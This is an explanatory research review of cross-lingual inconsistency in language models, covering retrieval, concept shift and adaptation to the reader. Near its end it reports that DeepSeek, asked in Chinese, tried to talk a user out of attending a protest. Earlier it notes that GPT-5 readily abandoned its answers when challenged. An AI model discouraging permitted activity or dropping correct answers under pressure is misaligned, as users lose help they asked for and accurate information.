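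Piratla and colleagues tried something similar on ECLeKTic, the test built from facts found in only one language's Wikipedia. They asked each question in the new language but kept the names as written in the original. With Gemini 2.0 models, this recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy lost between languages. The share is larger partly because it excludes facts that the model doesn't know in any language. The original spelling also reveals the source language, and Goldman and colleagues had found that naming that language helps a little by itself. Even so, most of the loss seems tied to names, much as Ai and colleagues' experiment with foreign names in English sentences suggested.

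### How repeated sampling separates noise from a different answer

If retrieval is merely unreliable, the right answer should still be the most likely one in the weaker language. Piratla and colleagues call this an *unbiased* error. The model ranks the possible answers in the same order as in the stronger language but gives them more even probabilities, as raising the sampling temperature would. In a *biased* error, a different answer becomes the most likely.

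Their question about the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, with invented percentages, shows how repeated sampling tells the two apart. In Hindi, the model says 1992 on 90% of runs, and 1982 or 2002 on 5% each. In Hebrew, there are two possibilities:

- With an unbiased error, it says 1992 half the time, and 1982 or 2002 a quarter of the time each.
- With a biased error, it says 1982 half the time, and 1992 or 2002 a quarter of the time each.

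Now ask several times in each language and keep the most frequent answer, breaking ties at random. The Hindi and Hebrew answers will agree this often:

| Replies per language | Unbiased error | Biased error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 26% |
| 10 | 73% | 14% |
| 100 | over 99% | under 1% |

With more replies, agreement rises if the error in Hebrew is unbiased and falls if it is biased. Averaging the years also distinguishes the two cases, because the Hebrew average approaches 1992 if the error is unbiased and 1989.5 if it is biased, while the Hindi average is 1992 either way.

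The difference between languages shrank steadily as Piratla and colleagues combined more real answers, up to ten, so they consider most of the errors unbiased. They also showed the model a question together with five translations of it, none in the script of the original. The share of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

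This is probably the best evidence for the retrieval view, since the right answer turns up without any hint. But Piratla and colleagues say they don't know where the uncertainty comes from, and they warn that the result may not hold for languages that are rare in the training data.

### Steering English prompts towards other languages' answers

On questions with several right answers, like many of those in Manev's study, a model may favour one answer in English and another in Bulgarian. If it can retrieve both answers regardless of the prompt language, an English prompt should be able to elicit the answer it favours in Bulgarian.

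Manev's measure of the difference between two languages is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, calculated from how often each answer came up in ten runs at each of two temperatures. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers and *M* is their average, the distance is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √( ½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*) )

The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. Suppose a model calls someone a poet in eight out of ten English replies and a politician in two, and does the reverse in Bulgarian. *M* then gives each answer a probability of one half, and the distance is 0.53. In the study, the average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean.

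Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts the way it answers German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. One method, *persona prompting*, told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the corresponding country.

Another approach was to change the activations directly. Manev ran the model on English questions twice, once with the answer it prefers in Bulgarian and once with the answer it prefers in English. He then averaged the difference between the activations in one layer. Adding this average to the activations while the model answers new questions should push it towards the answers it prefers in Bulgarian. Manev searched 48 layers and 15 strengths to find the best of each.

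Of the three versions of this test, the one with the clearest results gave these distances from the target language:

| Target | Plain English prompt | With persona | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |

The Spanish improvements were not statistically significant. The persona had little effect on answers about ordinary facts, but changing the activations could make many of them worse. In one setting, the Bulgarian version of this change made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for only 36.

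The methods differed even more on everyday situations, such as what to do with a dozen empty plastic bottles, which people in Germany return to the supermarket for the deposit. With a plain English prompt, the model chose the target country's option 32.7% of the time. The persona raised that to 86.0%, while changing the activations raised it to only 33.3%.

Manev concludes that inconsistency is at least partly a selection problem, because the model already has the other answers but doesn't pick them by default. This seems right, but a persona is a much bigger hint than a name because it specifies which country's answer to give. A model that gives that answer may just be reporting what Germans do. The persona also removed only 12 to 24% of the distance in the table, although some of the remaining distance is sampling noise.

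### Consistency training and answer formats

If the facts sit in a shared store, training that improves access to it on one test ought to help on others. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* checked this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It compared four approaches:

- shifting the activations for other languages towards those for English while the model answers
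- training the model to prefer a translation of its English answer
- training it to prefer the answer that most languages agree on
- training it to rank the candidate answers in the same order in every language, known as *direct consistency optimisation*

Direct consistency optimisation was the most reliable method. It raised RankC by 6 to 20 points for every model on every test it was trained for, and usually raised accuracy too.

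The gains didn't carry over well. Training on plain facts, where the answers are words, hardly changed the models' results on a test of academic and professional knowledge, where the answers are letters from A to D. Direct consistency optimisation on common-sense questions, which also have letters as answers, raised RankC on that test by 4 to 7 points. Common sense is no closer to professional knowledge than plain facts are, so the shared answer format is the likelier reason for the rise. Von Rad and colleagues suspected something similar when OLMo-2 improved on PolyFact without becoming more consistent.

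In one case, shifting the activations of a model called Aya raised its RankC on the knowledge test by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model had begun to choose the same letter almost every time, in every language.

These results count against the idea that consistency training gives a model access to a general store of knowledge. They are less of a problem for the view that retrieval fails at particular names, because training on one set of names wouldn't necessarily help with another.

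### The language of the reasoning

A model that writes out its thinking can recall a fact in one language and answer in another, which seems to help. In Bajpai and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much higher HAT score with thinking turned on. The extra text gives the model more chances to produce a familiar form of the name.

Researchers can test whether the language a model thinks in matters by changing only that language and keeping the question fixed. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) did this and found that models don't always think in the language they are told to use. In one test, a model told to think in Spanish about English questions still thought in English 93% of the time. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) got around this by supplying the start of the model's reasoning in the required language.

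According to *When Models Reason in Your Language*, controlling which language models think in makes them less accurate. That could mean they recall less in some languages, or just that they reason worse in them. A test on simple facts, which need little reasoning, would better distinguish these explanations.

A cruder option is to have the model translate the question into English before answering. If models retrieved facts best in English, this should help every model. Piratla and colleagues found that it raised DeepSeek-R1's score on ECLeKTic from 23.7 to 36.2 but left GPT-5's about the same (50.9 and 50.1). Most ECLeKTic facts come from articles in other languages, so English may not be the best language for retrieving them.

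In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) kept the question the same and varied the language of the documents needed to answer it. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another says that she became chief of protocol. Translating documents like the first lowered the score by an average of 0.8 points across the models they tested, while translating documents like the second, which contain the answer, lowered it by 8.5.

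The models lose accuracy when they have to take an answer from one language and give it in another, even though the facts are in the prompt and they don't have to recall anything. This is consistent with a failure in producing the answer. But when Meng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify one model's errors, factual mistakes and imprecise answers were the most common, ahead of replies in the wrong language.

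### Does a fact that the model can't use count as a belief?

Even if the model has stored Curie's birthplace only once, a critic could deny that it believes, in Korean, that she was born in Warsaw. On a common philosophical view, believing something means being disposed to speak and act on it, and the stored fact makes no difference to anything the model says in Korean. Owning an encyclopedia doesn't give a person beliefs about everything in it, and perhaps the stored fact is like an unread page when the model is used in Korean.

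The usual reply is that a disposition can exist even when something blocks it. A person who remembers a name after hearing its first letter knew the name all along, because one letter isn't enough to work it out. Adding "Marie Curie" in Latin letters to a Korean question is a similar hint, since it doesn't contain the answer, "Warsaw". The reply is stronger if "Warsaw" is the most frequent answer over many Korean runs, because the model is then already disposed to give it in Korean, though not very reliably.

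The reply is weaker if the model gives the right answer only after the whole question is translated into English, because that shows what the model can do in English, which the critic never denied. The reply also fails if the model says "Paris" on nearly every Korean run, keeps that answer when the question is reworded, and draws further conclusions from it. The Korean answer would then be doing everything a belief normally does, even if an English name in the prompt made the model answer "Warsaw".

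## The view that the words mean different things

A model that answers "yes" to a question in English and "no" in Japanese contradicts itself only if the question means the same thing in both languages. The two previous views assume that it does, so they conclude that at least one answer must be wrong. If there is a concept shift, as there may be between *religion* and *shūkyō*, the answers don't contradict each other.

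In a concept shift, even the best available translation of a word differs slightly in meaning from the original. A bad translation, by contrast, can be fixed by choosing a better word. For example, the French word *billion* means a million million, so a translator who carries the English word over unchanged makes the number a thousand times too large. Writing *milliard* instead corrects the mistake.

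### "Knowing how" in English and Japanese

Philosophers writing in English have argued since Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is just a matter of knowing facts. Both sides have mostly assumed that knowing how goes with being able, since an English speaker who says that Anna knows how to swim normally implies that she can. (There are exceptions, such as a pianist who has lost her arms.)

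Japanese has a phrase that matches "know how to" almost word for word, with a verb for "know" and a question word for "how". In *Knowing How in Japanese*, Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto (2019) argued that the phrase has no direct connection with ability. They suggested that it means something closer to knowing how one *ought* to do a thing, which a person can learn from a book.

Surveys of ordinary speakers support this. One survey asked people to mark sentences that sounded unnatural. In one of them, the speaker claims to know how to swim after reading a book about it, but admits they can't swim. About 63% of English speakers marked it, compared with 16% of Japanese speakers. For a similar sentence about wiggling one's ears, the figures were 76% and 19%. Around 80% of people in both languages objected to a sentence about someone who knows how to spell "silhouette" but can't spell it correctly,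 so the Japanese participants weren't simply more tolerant of odd sentences.

Later surveys used short stories and gave each participant only one, so that no story could influence the answer to another. In the first story, a student called Tom has never skied, but he has read a beginners' book from cover to cover and watched skiing videos repeatedly. In the second, a boy called Ken sings out of tune until his father hires a doctor to operate on him in his sleep. Ken knows nothing about the operation, but the next time he goes to karaoke he sings perfectly. Roughly 100 people answered each story in each language:

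| Share answering "yes" | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Does Tom know how to ski? | 19% | 68% |
| Does Ken know how to sing well? | 79% | 17% |

Most English speakers answer based on whether the person can do the activity, and presumably Tom can't ski yet, while Ken can sing. Most Japanese speakers answer based on whether the person has had instruction, which Tom has had and Ken hasn't.

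The researchers attributed this to the meaning of the phrases rather than to culture, mainly because the difference runs in both directions. If Japanese speakers were just more willing to credit people with knowledge, they would have said "yes" more often about Ken too. A cultural explanation would need two separate effects, one for each story. The researchers knew of no finding that Japanese people think reading a book is enough to make someone able to ski. They also found almost no Japanese text online that used the know-how phrase for a physical ability such as swimming, because people wrote "can" instead.

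They admit that this doesn't rule out a cultural explanation. The Japanese participants were also older on average and more often male than the English-speaking ones, although it's hard to see how that would push the answers up for Tom and down for Ken. A bigger reservation is that neither group was unanimous. About a third of the Japanese participants denied that Tom knows how to ski, and about a fifth of the English speakers accepted it. Speakers of the same language may use the phrase differently, or they may have read the story differently.

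Translating "knows how to ski" with the Japanese for "can ski" would not fully solve the problem. It would probably fit Tom and Ken better, but it would drop the idea of knowledge and give the wrong answer about the pianist.

Some philosophers would deny that both groups can be right. If "knowing how" names one real state of mind, whatever words people use for it, then the speakers of one language are mistaken about it. People can be mistaken in a similar way about what counts as a *whale*, and biologists can correct them. But here it would mean that most Japanese speakers misapply an everyday phrase of their own, and it is not clear what discovery could show that.

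### What chat systems answered in 2024

Researchers tested chat systems available in 2024 on know-how cases in English and Japanese. The systems disagreed with one another and did not always answer consistently. In one sharp contrast, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered "yes" to a case about riding a bike in all 20 English runs and none of the 20 Japanese runs, at a temperature of 0.5.

Chance can't explain that split, which would occur at most about once in a trillion attempts if "yes" had the same probability in both languages. But the low temperature may exaggerate how strongly the model favoured each answer. If the probability of "yes" is 84% at a temperature of 1, it rises to about 97% at 0.5, which is enough to produce 20 in a row in roughly half of all attempts.

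A single case also can't show that meaning is the cause, since the model might simply lean towards "no" in Japanese. The stories about Tom and Ken are more useful as a pair, because the majority answers reverse between them. Three kinds of model would answer as follows:

| | Tom, English | Tom, Japanese | Ken, English | Ken, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each phrase as most of its speakers do | no | yes | yes | no |
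| Uses the English concept in both languages | no | no | yes | yes |
| Uses the English concept, but always says "no" in Japanese | no | no | yes | no |

To count as evidence of a concept shift, a model's Japanese answers should be "yes" about Tom and "no" about Ken, because a habit of always giving the same answer can't produce that combination.

Two of the products tested in 2024 were built on the same model but behaved differently. A chat product adds its own instructions and settings to the model, and sometimes a search tool, so part of the variation presumably came from those additions and not from what the model had learned about either phrase. The researchers also tested only a few cases and ran each only a few times. Their results show that a chatbot could give opposite know-how judgments in two languages, but they do not show that it did so for the same reason people do. Newer models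 have since replaced those systems.

Another check is to point out the conflict and see whether the model retracts one of its answers. A fluent bilingual wouldn't need to, because they could explain that the two phrases mean different things. A model that retracts an answer is treating the two as contradictory, but this is weak evidence because models readily change their answers when challenged, as GPT-5 did in Geng and colleagues' debates. A better test would replace "knows how to ski" with a description of what Tom has learned and what he can do.

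### How much translations differ in general

"Know how" is one phrase in one pair of languages, and philosophers picked it because they suspected a difference. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, looked at 1,010 common meanings in 41 languages. They relied on *word embeddings*, lists of numbers calculated from the contexts in which each word appears, in this case in each language's own Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. For English *beautiful* and French *beau*, the comparison works like this:

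1. Find the words closest to *beautiful* in English. They include *colourful* (with a similarity of 0.55), *love* (0.53) and *delicate* (0.51).
2. Look up how close the French translations of those words are to *beau*. The figures are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of figures. For these three words alone, it is only about 0.16.
4. Do the same starting from the French word, and average the two correlations. The result is the *semantic alignment* of the pair.

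Averaged over many pairs of languages, some of the results were:

| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Number words, units of time, close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Comparing English with itself, using two different collections of text, gives an average alignment of only 0.53. By that standard, *dog* translates well and *feather* poorly. Alignment was highest for words with a fixed place in a tight system, such as numbers. *Five* is related to *ten* almost exactly as Spanish *cinco* is to *diez*. Even number words differ slightly between languages. The Hungarian word for "seven" also means "week", and words with several meanings tend to align less well.

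Words aligned better between languages whose speakers live close together or have similar cultures, and between languages that are historically related. These factors accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment.

The method measures the contexts in which people use a word, which isn't quite the same as measuring what the word applies to. Feathers could come up in different contexts in French and English Wikipedia even if the two languages' words for them applied to exactly the same objects. Human judgments support the method only weakly. People's ratings of how closely translations match correlated with alignment at 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

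A comparison with picture naming comes closer to testing what words apply to. Speakers of six languages had named 750 pictures, and the languages differed in how far their speakers agreed on a name. All the Spanish speakers called a clothes hanger *percha*, for instance, but only 33% of the Italians used the most common Italian answer, *appendino*. Thompson and colleagues found that alignment was lower for pictures where the level of agreement differed more between languages.

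They found no link between alignment and how concrete a word is. But *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, 2023) found that abstract meanings do vary more than concrete ones. It used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. If that finding is right, questions about religion or fairness are more likely to be affected by concept shift than questions about dogs. Both studies found that meanings vary more between distant cultures.

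Speakers of different languages can still share concepts even if some of their words differ in meaning. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, 2025) used brain scans of people listening to the same story in English, Chinese or French. A statistical model trained to predict brain activity in speakers of one language could also predict it in speakers of another. But people can follow the same story without applying every word to the same cases. If English and Japanese speakers heard Tom's story told equally well in their own languages, they would still disagree about whether he knows how to ski.

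### Do models learn these differences?

A model that learns words from their contexts should pick up at least some of these differences. *Double Trouble* gives some support to this, finding that a second language shifts a model's English concepts. Its 40 small models had the same design and the same source of English text, and the second language was one of eight. The researchers used 3,000 common English words to align the models' internal representations, and measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white. For example, *wedding dress* might fall nearer to red in a model also trained on Chinese.

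The shift appeared in all 32 comparisons, including those where the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a scale depending on the second language.

So a model's English concepts may be influenced by its other languages. But the models had only 310 million parameters, and the researchers measured the models' internal states rather than their answers. They can't say whether differences in word meaning caused the movement, since fitting several languages into a small model could have a similar effect.

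*When Meanings Meet* (2026), which follows how shared concepts develop during training, gives a hint of language-specific senses. The researchers averaged a concept's representation over many pairs of languages and had the model produce a word from the average. The dominant shared sense remained, but senses specific to one pair disappeared, which suggests that the separate representations had contained these pair-specific senses. A model would need something like them to use "know how" one way in English and its counterpart another way in Japanese.

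### A different concept, or a badly learned one?

When a model's concept differs between two languages, the words themselves may differ in meaning, or the model may have learned one of the languages poorly. Both answers can be right only in the first case.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. For each concept, they used pairs of texts with opposite values. A request for a tutorial on making breakfast, for instance, went with a request for one on making a bomb. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are a model's activations for the two texts in pair *i*, and there are *N* pairs, the concept's direction in that language is

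*v* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*)

A model represents a concept similarly in two languages if its directions for that concept nearly coincide. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, the English directions were unlike those for the other languages. Models trained on a different mixture of languages showed a different pattern, and Xu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the unequal amounts of training text in each language.

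This result mostly reflects how well each model had learned to recognise the examples in each language. It isn't evidence that the Japanese have a different concept of fairness, because every language received the same examples, written in English and translated with Google Translate. Xu and colleagues deliberately left cultural differences in values for later work.

Their results suggest a way to tell a real difference in meaning from a badly learned concept. A real difference between English and Japanese should appear in any model that handles both languages well, and it should match how Japanese speakers use the word. A difference caused by a badly learned concept should shrink in models trained on more Japanese.

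Models can also make the opposite mistake and carry a concept from one language into another where it doesn't belong. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, call this *spilling*. In their example, a model wrote a French sentence about trees tied together with *cravates* (neckties), apparently because the English word *tie* covers both neckties and things that bind.

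The study had GPT-4o translate 100 English words with many senses into nine languages, then asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. Another model checked those meanings against dictionaries in that language. It rejected an average of 20% of the meanings from the best model and 41% from the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. In Japanese, it rejected about 23% of the meanings from each of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

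These rates are more useful for comparing models than for counting real errors. The task asks for five meanings, which a word may not have, so it pushes models to invent some. The checking model also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time. About 70% of the rejected meanings appeared in English dictionaries, which suggests that English is their main source. But the English words were chosen because they have so many senses, so some invented meanings would match by chance.

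Spilling makes a model more consistent across languages. A model that applied the English concept of knowing how in Japanese would answer "no" about Tom and "yes" about Ken in both languages. It would score perfectly on cross-lingual consistency but disagree with most Japanese speakers about both stories.

### Agreement across languages, or with each language's speakers?

The researchers who tested the 2024 chat systems describe two norms that conflict in such cases. Under the first, a model should give the same judgment about the same case in every language. Under the second, which they call *folk-consistency*, it should agree with ordinary speakers of the language it is using. No model can satisfy both on Tom's story. A model that says "no" in both languages disagrees with 68% of the Japanese participants, and one that says "yes" in both disagrees with 81% of the English speakers. If a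 model follows the majority in each language, it gives two different answers.

Training methods that reward matching answers presuppose the first norm. The researchers question whether that is always desirable and see the systems' mixed answers as a sign that developers' own policies conflict.

For a date or a dose of medicine, the first norm is the right one, since a Japanese-speaking user needs the same answer as an English-speaking one. Where a concept differs between the languages, enforcing that norm would make the model use a Japanese phrase in a way that most Japanese speakers consider wrong. Folk-consistency can also lead to errors, because the speakers of a language can share a false belief as well as a meaning. What most people say is good evidence of what "know how" means but poor evidence of whether a medicine works. Choosing between the norms for a given question therefore requires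 knowing whether the words differ in meaning, which is often what is in dispute.

It is also unclear how a model should match speakers who disagree. A model that always says Tom knows how to ski matches the Japanese majority, while one that says so on 68% of runs matches the spread of opinion but gives about one user in three the minority answer. GPT-4o gave 20 identical answers in each language, making it far more uniform than either group of people was on Tom or Ken.

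Answering differently in different languages also doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to the views of each language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models made systematically different moral judgments in different languages but generally did best in English, even when the researchers compared the answers in each language with the majority judgment of people who had responded in that language. English prompts also did best against judgments originally in Chinese. If the models had learned each language's moral concepts, one would expect Chinese prompts to match those judgments best. Much of the variation on moral questions therefore looks more like weaker performance outside English than a faithful reflection of what the words mean to their speakers.

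## The view that the model adapts to the speaker it expects

A model may also answer differently in different languages because it expects a different reader in each. On this view, a question in Japanese is evidence that a Japanese person is asking, and the model adapts its answer to that person. Its beliefs and the meanings of its words can stay the same, as they can when a doctor explains an illness one way to a child and another way to a colleague.

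Training could produce this adaptation in two ways. A model that has only learned to predict text continues a Japanese question as Japanese writers would, in effect taking on a *role*. Developers then train it further to give answers that users like, which encourages it to suit its *audience*. Role and audience usually match, but they can differ, for instance if someone asks a model in English to answer as a Korean.

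### If the language is only a clue

Let *r* stand for the kind of reader who might be asking. If the prompt language matters only as evidence about the reader, the chance of a given answer is

*p*(answer | language) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*r* | language) × *p*(answer | *r*)

Suppose a model would answer "yes" to "Is Shinto a religion?" 20% of the time for a reader in Japan and 80% of the time for a reader elsewhere. If it assigns a 90% probability to the reader being in Japan when the question is in Japanese, and 5% when it is in English, it will answer "yes" 26% of the time in Japanese and 77% in English.

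Now the reader mentions living in Osaka. The language of the question then adds little information about the reader's country, so the model should say "yes" about 20% of the time in both languages. If the answers still differ a lot, something other than the reader's country is probably affecting them.

### Bilingual people in opinion surveys

People's survey answers also vary with the language of the interview. The political scientists Taeku Lee and Efrén Pérez compared English and Spanish interviews in two large surveys of Latinos in the United States, from 1989–90 and 2006. According to Pacific Standard's *Where Do Latinos Stand on Major Political Issues?*, they found reliable differences on most of the questions they examined. People interviewed in English were more patriotic towards the US, while those interviewed in Spanish trusted government officials more. The differences remained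 after Lee and Pérez controlled for education, national origin, citizenship, generation and other factors.

They suggested, among other things, that respondents try to guess what the interviewer wants to hear, which is close to the adaptation view of models. But Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, had already found that the wish to give acceptable answers didn't fully explain the effect. He proposed that each language brings out its own meanings, experiences and attitudes.

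Experiments that assign the language at random give better evidence, because people who choose Spanish may differ from people who choose English in ways that researchers can't control for. In two such experiments, bilingual Latinos expressed both a stronger American identity and a stronger Latino identity in English, but their party loyalties hardly changed. The stronger Latino identity is the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to please an English-speaking interviewer. One explanation is that a language makes the ideas people learned in it easier to recall, which is more like retrieval than adapting to the listener.

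The direction of the effect can also be hard to predict. Pérez, Jessica HyunJeong Lee and colleagues, in *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, expected Spanish interviews to increase support for COVID-19 rules by reminding people of norms of helping others. Among 1,645 bilingual adults, those interviewed in Spanish supported the rules less, whichever norms the researchers had primed. So a difference between languages isn't good evidence of adaptation to a listener, even in people.

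### Polyglots and multitudes

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) contrasts two ways a multilingual model might behave. Under the *polyglot* hypothesis, the model gives the same answer in every language, like one person who speaks several. Under the *multitude* hypothesis, its answers depend on the language, as if it contained many single-language models with different values.

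Labat and colleagues took their questions from the European Values Study, a large international survey. Human translators had already produced it in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, so poor machine translation can't explain the results. For each question and language, they made 720 versions of the prompt by varying the order of the five possible answers, the symbols that labelled them and the prompt's last character. They recorded the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

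Most of the more than thirty models changed their answers too much across these trivial variations to be worth analysing. Only seven passed the first round of ten questions and went on to answer all 24. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer only 59% of the time.

To find out how much of the remaining variation came from language, Labat and colleagues used *mutual information*. It measures how much less uncertain a model's response *R* is once the language *L* is known:

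*I*(*R*; *L*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *L*), where *H*(*R*) = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four scores 1 bit. A model that tosses a coin in every language scores 0, although its overall mix of answers is the same. These are the four questions with the highest average scores and the three with the lowest, together with the most common answer of one large model, Qwen2.5 72B, in each of the eight languages:

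| Topic of the question | Average score (bits) | Qwen2.5 72B: agree / neutral / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Needing a job to develop one's talents | 0.56 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Children's duty to care for ailing parents | 0.43 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Putting work before spare time | 0.39 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children as a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Same-sex couples being equally good parents | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
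| Taxes to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Favouring men over women for jobs | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 |

The same model can therefore answer questions about sex discrimination consistently across languages, yet give answers about work that vary with the language. Labat and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless made their answers about discrimination and the environment consistent, but not their answers about work and family.

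That would fit a limited kind of adaptation. Russians and Norwegians presumably disagree about same-sex parents, so a model that simply followed its readers should also have answered that question differently across languages. The differences on work and family may not be adaptation at all. Labat and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with those of real Europeans. A model with separate values in each language would produce the same pattern, and a shift in what "duty" means might too.

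### Five Western European languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested whether models express different political opinions in different languages, as surveys show people do in different European countries. They asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from voting advice applications, websites that match people to parties. Six models answered steadily enough to analyse.

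Overall, the models' answers in each of the other four languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The answers did differ on a few individual issues, such as showing more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian. The models differed from one another far more than any of them differed between languages.

Answers can agree by coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues also tried to change models' opinions. They trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version of each model and right-wing answers in another. The answers shifted in much the same way in all five languages, whereas only the English answers should have moved if the models held separate opinions in each language. The one significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the right-wing version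 of Llama 3.1 8B.

This is good evidence that these two models, at least, don't have separate political opinions in these languages. It is weaker evidence against adaptation, because a model with one set of opinions could still adjust how it expresses them. The training may also have taught the models to take a side regardless of who is asking. English and Spanish reveal little about a reader's country, since people in dozens of countries use them. The Swiss referendum questions have the opposite problem, because the reader is probably Swiss whichever of the four languages is used. Still, German and Italian readers are easier to place, and the models' answers hardly differed between those two languages.

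### Writing about China and the United States

Adaptation should be easier to find where two communities write very differently about the same subject. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. The models wrote letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts about these issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, covering 100 kinds of request, three framings of each issue and two languages. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each text supported or criticised its subject.

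On issues about China, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese:

| Model | Mostly or only positive, English → Chinese | Mostly or only negative, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% → 31% | 33% → 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% → 22% | 40% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% → 38% | 34% → 15% |
| Qwen3 | 13% → 39% | 27% → 11% |

The prompt language made the largest difference on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governing and China's response to COVID-19. GPT-4o-mini's texts about Xi were mostly neutral in English and usually supportive in Chinese. On many issues about the United States, the country that had developed the model mattered more. Switching to Chinese raised the share of negative texts from 19% to 30% in the two Chinese models but slightly lowered it in the two American ones. A model that only adapted to Chinese readers should presumably have become more critical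 whoever built it. (Some of the "American" issues were really about China's diplomacy, though, which makes the comparison less clear.)

These results fit the adaptation view well, but they are weak evidence about the models' own opinions. Someone who asks in Chinese for a letter to their boss will send it to a boss who reads Chinese, and a human ghostwriter would take that into account. Lim and Röttger also suggest that the results could arise because Chinese training text contains more Chinese accounts of these events. A model could have learned different claims from those accounts, which would support the separate-belief view, or it could have learned what Chinese readers expect, and the tone of a letter doesn't show which of these happened.

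### How well the answers fit the speakers

Models' answers to requests for everyday advice give clearer signs that they infer where the reader lives. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, without any cultural details, and gave them to five small and medium-sized models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It usually picked the culture associated with the prompt language. Because it had to choose one of six cultures, some of its choices may rest on slight hints, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models took a question in Hindi as a sign that the reader lives in India.

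If models adapt well, their answers should resemble those of the people they are adapting to. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They asked it to rate how justifiable various actions were, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using the original wording of two international surveys in each country's languages. They compared its average rating over ten runs with the ratings people in that country had given.

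The model's answers varied by language but were closest to the opinions of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. On divorce, abortion and similar matters, the answers clustered around the range of Western opinion. The answers condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes almost uniformly, while people's opinions varied more.

A defender could say that the model adapts to the people who write online, or to a stereotype, and gets the real population wrong. That may be right, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any difference between languages would then count as adaptation to some real or imagined speaker.

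The results of a small informal test in March 2026 only partly fit this view. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each language. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for abortion and premarital sex and raised the score for Islam, as might happen if the models were adapting to a conservative Muslim reader. But the score for Christianity also tended to rise, and both models rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese. Scores for gender equality and democracy were fairly stable, like the fixed answers that Labat and colleagues found.

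The journalist Kelsey Piper found even less adaptation in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025). She paid translators to put 15 questions into five languages and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each version three times. Most answers hardly differed from the English ones. One exception was a question from someone whose sister thinks it's dangerous to go to a protest. In English, DeepSeek explained how to reassure the sister. In Chinese, it also tried to talk the person out of going. That might be sensible advice for a reader in China, but ChatGPT readily helped in Chinese, so the language alone doesn't produce this response. DeepSeek's developer may have trained it to be cautious about protests when it answers in Chinese.

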